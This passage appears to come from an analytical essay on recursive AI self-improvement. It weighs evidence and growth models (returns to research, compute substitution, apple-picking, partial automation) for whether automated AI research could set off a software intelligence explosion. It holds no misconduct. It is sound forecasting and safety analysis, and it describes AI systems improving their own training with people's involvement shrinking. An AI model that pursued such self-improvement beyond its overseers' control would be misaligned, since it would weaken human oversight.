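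Their findings are compatible with the successes of autoresearch and AlphaEvolve, where a person had already decided what to measure. An open research question requires someone to decide which experiment would be informative and when to abandon an approach. An expert quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) says that people still choose which part of the code self-improving software should work on, and that the loop may stop after one round if the AI can't tell whether its work is good.

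#### Does better judgement matter?

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even if it lacks good judgement about what to study. It says that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most of the work in between is scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Agents already do much of that work. If people choose the directions and leave the rest to agents, each researcher can oversee far more experiments.

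This is a plausible account of how researchers spend their time, but it is less convincing about where the gains come from, because Gundlach and colleagues trace much of the progress in pretraining to just two innovations. If large gains depend mainly on rare ideas, agents that speed up everything else will help only to the extent that faster experiments lead people to those ideas sooner. The correction of Kaplan's rule is a hopeful example, because it came from carefully measuring many training runs, which agents can do.

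Agents may also be acquiring some judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

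Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had made a poor decision, so those figures do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. On another 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The increase from 51% to 64% suggests that newer models are better at avoiding some mistakes. However, choosing the next step in a session is much easier than choosing a research question, and the judge was itself a version of Claude.

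### How far the gains have carried

A gain found in a small experiment contributes to recursive self-improvement only if it holds in larger systems and helps with the next round of research. The table compares the searches on both counts.

| Search | What it improved | Did the gain hold at larger scale? | Did the improved system become better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Mistaken design choices and settings | Yes, in a model twice as deep but still small | No, the agent did not change |
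| AlphaEvolve's kernel | Wasted computation | Yes, in Gemini's training, where it saved 1% | Only through slightly cheaper training |
| Anthropic's training-code test | Wasted computation | Not designed to measure this | Newer models scored higher, but the test does not show why |
| AMD port | The cost of moving to other chips | Yes, for one model's prompt processing | Only through access to more chips |
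| ASI-Arch | Missing architectural ideas | Not established for large models | No, it only accumulated experimental results |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffolding | Not applicable, as no new model was trained | Probably somewhat, through better coding |
| AIDE² | A research agent's scaffolding | Not applicable, for the same reason | Better at research, but not shown to be better at rewriting itself |

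The gains that reached a leading company's systems came from low-level code, where changes can be checked exactly. The two searches that changed an agent's own code came closest to recursion, but they did not change the underlying model. None of the seven searches found a better way to train a leading model and then used that model to find an even better way.

AI companies may have gone further in private. Anthropic showed investors a chart of its pretraining compute multiplier rising on a logarithmic scale from July 2024 to October 2026. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, takes the curve as a sign that algorithmic progress is speeding up. He also says algorithmic improvements are close to being automated.

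The chart is weak evidence for either claim. Its vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, its points are based on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT called it empty of content for that reason, while a former Anthropic employee replied that the footnote is ordinary legal wording. Even an accurate curve would not separate the multipliers that Claude found from those that people found. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, gave investors a forecast that progress could speed up further as Claude discovers multipliers by itself.

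## When the loop speeds itself up

If Claude starts to discover compute multipliers by itself, as Tom Brown expects, Anthropic's progress should get faster. Whether it keeps getting faster depends on whether research effort grows more quickly than improvements become harder to find.

### A race between effort and difficulty

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The number of researchers doubles each time but the work triples, so progress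 slows.

Suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. No matter how many doublings there are, they never take more than eight months in total. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is the case where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes the same two months.

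The economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, describes the same race more generally. In one common form it is

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *c* × *R*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

where *A* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of *A*. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so λ is usually lower. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.41, unless research effort increases.

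While people do the research, *R* depends mostly on how many of them a company hires and how many chips it buys. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation, and adjusting the constant, gives

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *c* × *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>

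The growth rate rises as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, because the exponent is then positive, and falls if λ is smaller. Growth therefore accelerates only if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1.

The ratio *r* is also called the *returns to research*, because it is the number of doublings of software efficiency that follow from one doubling of cumulative research effort. This lets researchers estimate *r* while people are still doing the work. When software improves at a steady rate, research effort must grow just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. Dividing the growth rate of *A* by the growth rate of *R* therefore gives *r*.

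### Two worked cases

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.6</sup>, or 1.52, while the greater difficulty divides it by 1.41. The growth rate rises by about 7%, and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before.

With more crowding (λ = 0.35, β = 0.5), *r* is 0.7. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by only 1.27, while the added difficulty divides it by 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. The table compares both cases with steady growth, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

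| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 17 months |

Acceleration can therefore be gentle at first. If *r* = 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the second is only 12 days shorter, a difference too small to detect with today's measures of software efficiency. But each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so the infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 times the length of the first doubling. All the doublings together would take about seven and a half years.

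The value of *r* determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply. Forethought ignores crowding in its illustrations, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1 and makes the changes much larger. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last instead of 11%. If the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings still give roughly a 30-fold improvement in under a year, which Forethought considers similar to the present yearly improvement in AI from software and hardware together. With *r* at 3 and the same first month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

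A laboratory that had just automated its research could therefore make very fast progress for a year even if that progress was slowing throughout. An outside observer might call it an explosion whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

### Why the doublings must end

Taken literally, the *r* = 1.2 case reaches infinite efficiency on a definite date. This is impossible because any useful computation takes some operations, which limits how much a fixed set of chips can do. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of growth hyperbolic and notes that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow it long before it would become infinite. The curve then flattens into an S shape. The report adds that nobody knows where these frictions would begin for automated AI research.

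In the growth equation, β rises as the limit gets closer. At the limit, *r* is zero because no amount of effort brings further progress. The equation with a fixed *r* therefore describes only part of the curve, and an *r* above 1 today does not indicate how long that part is.

Forethought argues that the limit is unlikely to be only just above the point where AI can automate AI research. People are the first animals on Earth able to do science, and there is no reason to think they are the best possible. The first such AI systems will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that more efficient ways of learning exist. This is a reasonable argument that there is some room for improvement, but it doesn't establish how much. In a discussion of the paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors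 accepted that its estimates of the limits were especially speculative and that the uncertainty was much wider than the range in its simulations. A wider range makes a short acceleration and a very large one both more likely.

### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers need a record of how fast some kind of software improved and how fast the effort behind it grew. Forethought draws mostly on Epoch AI's studies of several fields and adds a rough calculation of its own for algorithms in general.

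| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Forethought gives image recognition the most weight of these because it is closest to current AI. The estimate covers the decade from 2012 and measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its 90% range, 0.8 to 2.4, includes values on both sides of 1. The estimate is for training efficiency, whereas the imaginary researchers above multiply because the software takes less compute to run. Forethought mentions a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI in which *r* for language models was at least as high, but gives no figure.

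The estimate for algorithms in general is much cruder. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of about 4. Few programmers work on inventing better algorithms, so their numbers may be a poor measure of the effort that went into improving them. Forethought itself advises treating the result with particular caution.

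It then raises its estimate for AI in two steps. Better scaffolding, fine-tuning and ways to run a model faster add to the gains from better training methods, which might increase *r* by up to a factor of two. Software research also gives models new abilities, which efficiency figures don't include, and accounting for these might double *r* again. The resulting best guess is about 1 to 4. For comparison, historical estimates for computer hardware are around 7, although Forethought thinks they may be somewhat too high.

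Finally, it lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because some of the progress credited to past researchers may have come from their growing supply of hardware.

The final range includes both of the worked cases, so it can't show whether progress would accelerate. The factor-of-two adjustments are based on judgement rather than measurement, and they are large enough to change the answer. Doubling or halving the image recognition figure of 1.4 gives 2.8 or 0.7, which fall on either side of 1. Forethought concludes that a software-only acceleration is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all the research. The evidence supports taking the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that *r* is above 1.

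### Cunningham and colleagues' test

In Forethought's simple model, each improvement adds more copies of the same researcher. A better training recipe can also produce a more capable researcher from the same compute. The September 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues includes this effect through its *core feedback loop*, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then improves the algorithms further.

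They measure each link in the loop with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of a chain of links is the product of its elasticities. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The strength of the loop is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. To this they add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of new discoveries, which doesn't pass through AI capability at all. Progress accelerates if

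direct effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on discovery) > 1

This generalizes the earlier condition. In the growth equation, the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through AI researchers has strength λ, so their sum is more than 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Without the loop, acceleration would require a direct effect above 1, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, and steady progress has depended on ever more researchers.

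#### The 15% threshold

To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

The return to research is again *r*, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on Ho and colleagues' single scale. A model gains about 6.5 points on the index for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that more efficient software has the same effect. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

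Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. For the condition to be met, the switch from 4.7 to 4.8 alone would have had to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken nearly a twelvefold increase over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

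On these figures, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to speed itself up. Each improvement in software would eventually lead, through more capable AI, to smaller and smaller further improvements, the first about 56% as large as the original, the next 32%, and the next 18%.

#### How firm the verdict is

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from engineers' own reports, and a researcher who works four times as fast does not produce four times as much research if the experiments still need the same compute. A lower figure would strengthen their conclusion.

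Other plausible changes would weaken or even reverse it. They use the pretraining estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress. With Epoch AI's best guess of 10x for all software, and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% they estimate. But research inputs may be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

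The 9% is also an average over more than a year of rapid change. If nearly all the productivity gain came with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold instead of fourfold, those eight points were worth only 9% each. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect of each point has probably been growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is mainly useful for showing which numbers a laboratory would have to measure, and it is only weak evidence about whether the loop is still below the threshold.

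They also describe how acceleration could be real but narrow. The loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, where results are often easy to check, but not at most other economically useful work. A laboratory could find efficiency gains faster and faster while its models' judgement, or their ability to learn an unfamiliar job, improved much more slowly.

Revenue can create another loop, because more capable models earn more money to spend on chips and data, which help produce better models. This could keep progress accelerating even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to work more slowly across the whole economy.

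### The delay between one model and the next

In the growth equation, every improvement helps with research immediately, but a laboratory often has to train, test and release a new model before it benefits. Burtsev (2026) includes this delay in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* and examines what happens to a small extra improvement over successive development cycles.

The answer depends on a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

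*R*<sub>AI</sub> = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from cycle to cycle if *R*<sub>AI</sub> is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the simplest case, χ*a* equals λ and σ equals β, so *R*<sub>AI</sub> equals *r*.

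Laboratories can cross the threshold without a cleverer model by raising χ, the fraction of the potential benefit that reaches the next system. If *a* is 0.8, σ is 0.5 and χ is 60%, *R*<sub>AI</sub> is 0.96 and improvements fade. A company that tests and adopts good proposals more efficiently might raise χ to 75%, which brings *R*<sub>AI</sub> to 1.2. People can remain involved throughout, as long as they don't hold up too many useful changes.

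The length of the delay, τ, doesn't affect whether *R*<sub>AI</sub> is above 1, but it limits how fast improvements can build on each other. An extra improvement can multiply by at most *R*<sub>AI</sub> in each cycle, so its growth rate can't exceed ln(*R*<sub>AI</sub>)/τ. If *R*<sub>AI</sub> is 1.2 and the delay is six months, doubling takes at least about 23 months, or nearly four cycles. More researchers or chips can bring a laboratory closer to this limit but not past it. Shortening the cycle to three months would halve the minimum doubling time.

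A fixed delay also removes the impossible result from the worked case, in which efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date, because research at any moment depends on the models available one cycle earlier, and those had finite abilities. Growth could still be extremely fast if cycles were short or became shorter as the software improved.

Burtsev stresses that fast progress does not prove that a loop is amplifying itself. A company that triples its staff and chips every year may improve its models rapidly with *R*<sub>AI</sub> at only 0.5. A self-amplifying loop can also be missed, because just above the threshold, improvements amplify so slowly that progress looks ordinary, as with the 12-day difference between the first two doublings in the earlier example. To tell these situations apart, researchers would have to measure how much each improvement contributes to later research, not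 just how fast benchmark scores rise.

Several companies can also cross the threshold together even if none does alone. Suppose two equal companies each have an *R*<sub>AI</sub> of 0.6 from their own improvements, and ideas that pass from one to the other add 0.5. The combined value is 1.1, so improvements amplify across the pair. Ideas pass between companies through published papers, shared software and researchers who change jobs, while secrecy reduces this exchange. An estimate based on one company's internal data could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

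Burtsev's scenarios illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured χ, *a* or σ at a real laboratory. The model is most useful for showing that more research effort, a stronger loop and a shorter cycle have different effects, even though all three can make progress look faster.

### What a stock of flaws can do

All these models assume there is always another idea to find, even if it takes more effort. A search for flaws may be different, because any one agent can find only some of the flaws in a training recipe, and once it has found them, running it for longer achieves little.

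Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare this to a person and a robot picking apples from a tree. The robot is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches. If *h* is the share of apples within its reach, the share left on the tree is

*h* × e<sup>−(*P* + *S*)</sup> + (1 − *h*) × e<sup>−*P*</sup>

where *P* is the amount of picking by people and *S* the amount by robots, each adjusted for speed. Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and no person helps. With *S* at 1, about 75% of the apples remain. With *S* at 3, about 62% remain. No amount of further robot picking brings the figure below 60%.

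This is a one-off gain. When people return to the tree, fewer apples are left, but each hour of work removes the same percentage of them as it did before the robot arrived. Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with the usual economic models, in which better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. Those models summarise all progress so far in a single number such as *A*. The apple-picking model counts the flaws that agents can reach separately from the ones they can't, so two recipes with the same efficiency can leave an agent with very different room for improvement.

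Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, in March 2026, agents could improve well-optimised code by about as much as a professional could in a week. Elsewhere in the same paper they put it at a month, so the estimate is loose. More importantly, they claim that running the same agent twice doesn't give two weeks of progress, because the first run makes most of the improvements the agent can find.

A later test on the nanoGPT speedrun supports this. Based on interviews with contributors, Cunningham and colleagues report that human labour on the contest costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agent result comes from a single run, so the exact point where progress levelled off is uncertain.

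AI agents in the contest had yet to make a large improvement. Two patches credited to AI cut the training time by about 1% each, one by replacing slow loops with faster library code and the other by combining two operations on the chip. People made many small changes too, but their original research also produced the optimiser Muon, which cut the training time by 21%.

#### Repeating an 11% gain

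Karpathy's autoresearch run cut the time to train a small model by 11%. Six successive cuts of that size would leave 0.89<sup>6</sup>, or just under half, of the original time, doubling efficiency. A laboratory might not get all six, so the table shows the percentage of the original training time that would remain under three assumptions about what happens after the first cut.

| Cuts made | Each cut is half the size of the last | Every cut is 11% | Each cut is one percentage point larger than the last |
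|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 84% | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 82% | 70% | 68% |
| 6 | 80% | 50% | 42% |

The apple-picking model predicts the shrinking cuts if a laboratory keeps running the same agent. Training time never falls much below 80% of the original, however long the search continues. A better agent could restore the cuts to 11%, and if a new one did so at regular intervals, efficiency would grow steadily. For growth to accelerate, the cuts have to get larger, as in the last column, or come at shorter and shorter intervals.

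The third row shows how hard it would be to recognise acceleration early. After three rounds, steady and growing cuts differ by only about two percentage points of the original training time. Frequent model releases make this harder still. Cunningham and Shetty expect each release to bring a jump followed by a plateau, but when there are many releases and scaffolding changes constantly, separate jumps could look like a smooth trend.

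#### When better models reach further

Flaw-finding can sustain acceleration only if each new model finds flaws its predecessor could not, and fixing them improves the next model by more than the previous round of fixes did. Cunningham and Shetty express this condition using METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Each doubling of the horizon must make the model good enough at optimisation to cause more than one doubling in the next generation.

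Whether the loop speeds itself up depends on how many flaws lie just beyond the reach of current models. If there are many, a slightly better agent finds a large new batch, and fixing them makes the next agent better still. If most of the remaining gains require deep ideas, a slightly better agent finds almost nothing new and the loop stalls. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining is closer to the second case, because its experiments are slow and expensive, while prompting and scaffolding offer more gains that agents can find cheaply.

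This is a problem for the argument from vulnerabilities. Agents may find many flaws in low-level code, but that code's share of the total cost limits the savings, as with Gemini's kernel. If AI can improve only some parts of the process, the result may be what Cunningham and colleagues call a *growth spurt*. It could meet the condition for acceleration for a while but would end once the parts that AI can't improve made up most of the cost.

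Results from security give some reason to expect that better models will find flaws that current ones miss. In Anthropic's logic-bug study, newer models found bugs that older ones had missed in the same code, even after accounting for bugs the newer models remembered. A stalled search for flaws in a training recipe might therefore start producing results again when the next model is released.

But finding those bugs did not help create the later models. In a self-sustaining loop, each model must be more capable because the previous one found flaws in its own training recipe.

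A laboratory could test for this acceleration. It could have one model search a training recipe for improvements until the gains stopped, train a successor with the improved recipe and no additional compute, and then have the successor search the same recipe with the same budget. Human researchers would have to leave the recipe alone during the test. If each successor found larger gains than its predecessor, the loop would be speeding itself up. If each found smaller gains, the laboratory would still have a cheaper way to train its models, but it would need people or more chips to keep up the pace.

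## Compute, training time and the tasks left to people

The growth equation has AI labour as its only input. A laboratory also needs chips for its experiments, months to train each large model, and people to do whatever its AI systems can't. A shortage of any of these could stall the loop even if *r* is above 1.

### Chips for experiments

A million AI researchers would make little progress if they had to share one chip for their experiments. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that limited compute was "the strongest objection" to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

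The objection depends on how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which here is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other helps.

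A standard formula with equal weights for the two inputs is

*R* = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where *R* is research effort, *K* is compute, *L* is labour by people and AI, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches *K* × 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> and can't go higher, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. The table shows how much research effort grows if compute stays the same.

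| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 0.91 | 3.0x | 18x | 1,024x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to the pace of software progress. Estimates of the elasticity from other parts of the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the present pace. Epoch AI has pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would put the ceiling at about six times. Progress would then slow near the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

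#### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of staff, pay, computing prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, and the companies bought so much more of it per researcher that the estimated elasticity was 2.58, a value at which a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research output.

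Their other calculation replaces raw compute with the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers because the largest models kept growing. This calculation gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that with any elasticity below 1, software progress could accelerate on fixed chips only if each discovery made the next one easier. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which they find implausible.

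The data can't show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption affects the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over time. It also determines the number of near-frontier experiments, so they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third ratio.

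A forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) describes a middle case in which the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute has about two-thirds of the weight in research. There is no ceiling, but doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, a 26% increase. This cuts the returns to research to about a third of their original value, which the summary puts below 1. By the same rule, *r* in the worked case would fall from 1.2 to 0.4, and progress would slow. Forethought made a smaller allowance for fixed hardware, only halving its range for *r*.

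A laboratory could measure the elasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI labour instead of people to save money. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more experiments from the same chips

Forethought replies that researchers need experiments rather than compute, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. With a 2x compute multiplier, a laboratory can train twice as many test models of a given capability on the same chips. AI researchers could also find bugs in an experiment before running it, and stop a run as soon as its result was clear.

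More efficient training doesn't let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips if those experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. A laboratory that finds a way to double training efficiency will use it in its largest run too. A test that takes 1% of that run's compute will still take 1%, so the same chips allow no more such tests than before, as Whitfill and Wu point out.

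Laboratories may be able to rely on smaller tests instead. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But extrapolating a thousandfold gives only a one-time increase in the number of useful experiments. To keep increasing that number with the same chips, AI researchers would have to learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a full run.

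Forethought also points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of possible near-frontier experiments therefore fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.8, because the number of researchers also grew quickly and could have made up for the drop in experiments.

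The answer probably depends on the kind of flaw, since checking coding errors and slow kernels takes far less compute than checking new designs. Forethought expects laboratories to shift towards the research that needs the least compute. That would help while improvements needing little compute remained, but under the apple-picking model, agents may use them up quickly.

Forethought thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because a ceiling below about 30x seems too low for the speedup from an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers. It says values in this range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 10x at one end of the range and 32x at the other, which suggests the difference matters sooner. In 2025, Forethought tentatively estimated a 10% to 40% chance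 that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

AI agents that do research also need chips to run on. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, any chip running an agent is unavailable for experiments, so the laboratory can't keep adding agents without eventually running fewer experiments.

### Months of training

Large training runs delay the next model and so limit how fast improvements can build on each other. Better software can shorten these runs. Forethought describes a two-month run followed by a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency. The laboratory could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. Repeating this would shorten the following run to about a week.

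According to Forethought, training runs could approach zero length as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last, but the cuts also have to stay large enough. If runs take 60, 50, 45 and 42.5 days, and each cut continues to be half the size of the one before, they never fall below 40 days. A laboratory also gives up some capability whenever it uses an efficiency gain to save time, which weakens the next round of research.

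Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. In its spreadsheet model, an explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if the run lasts 30 days. Except under very extreme assumptions, the explosion takes more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. The 100-day case is closer to the length of today's large runs. These rough simulations estimate how much time retraining might add, but they don't test whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate, because that is built in as an assumption.

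Laboratories can also improve a model between large training runs. Post-training takes less time than pretraining, and new scaffolding needs no training. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining data gives a one-time boost, but that developers might keep improving post-training data and that AI systems could help design reinforcement learning tasks. Nobody knows how much this work can improve a model before it needs new pretraining.

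Faster training also doesn't shorten the other steps between one model and the next. Suppose training takes 60 days and testing takes 30. If training becomes ten times faster, the cycle falls from 90 days to 36, most of which is now testing, so the whole cycle is only two and a half times as fast.

### When AI does only part of the work

The same arithmetic applies to research as a whole. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, then

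speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a project needs 100 hours of work and AI can do 90 of them ten times as fast, AI's part takes 9 hours. People still need 10 hours for theirs, so the project takes 19 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3x. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 10 human hours would limit the speed-up to 10x.

| Share of work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
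|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

Once AI is fast, a laboratory gains more from automating more of its work than from speeding up the parts it has already automated. If 90% of the work is automated and runs 100 times as fast, the overall speedup is about 9x. Making the automated part infinitely fast would raise that only to 10x, while automating 99% of the work at the same 100x speed would raise it to about 50x.

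The formula assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of human work. In practice, a laboratory might run hundreds of mediocre experiments in place of ten that an expert would have chosen. Tadepalli allows for this with an elasticity of substitution between research tasks, using a central value of 0.61. With 90% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, his formula gives a ceiling of about 370x instead of 10x. With AI labour worth 100 times the human staff, research effort rises about 68-fold.

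That is a very large difference to depend on one number, which Tadepalli takes from a model of automation across the whole economy. Running more experiments to make up for poor choices also uses more chips, but his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show when a laboratory would run short of compute.

#### A shrinking human share

The human share of the work could fall below 10%. Tadepalli estimates that each time METR's time horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. A human share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after the next. In the simple formula, the ceiling would rise from 10x to 25x and then to about 63x.

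Progress can therefore keep accelerating without AI research ever becoming fully automated. The human share has to shrink fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and AI labour also has to become cheaper fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research, similar to *r*, that must be above 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for the shrinking human share and only 1.07 for the falling cost of AI labour. If tasks could not replace one another at all, the first figure would still be about 1.35 with his other central values unchanged.

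Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37%, the human share shrank fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published estimates. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

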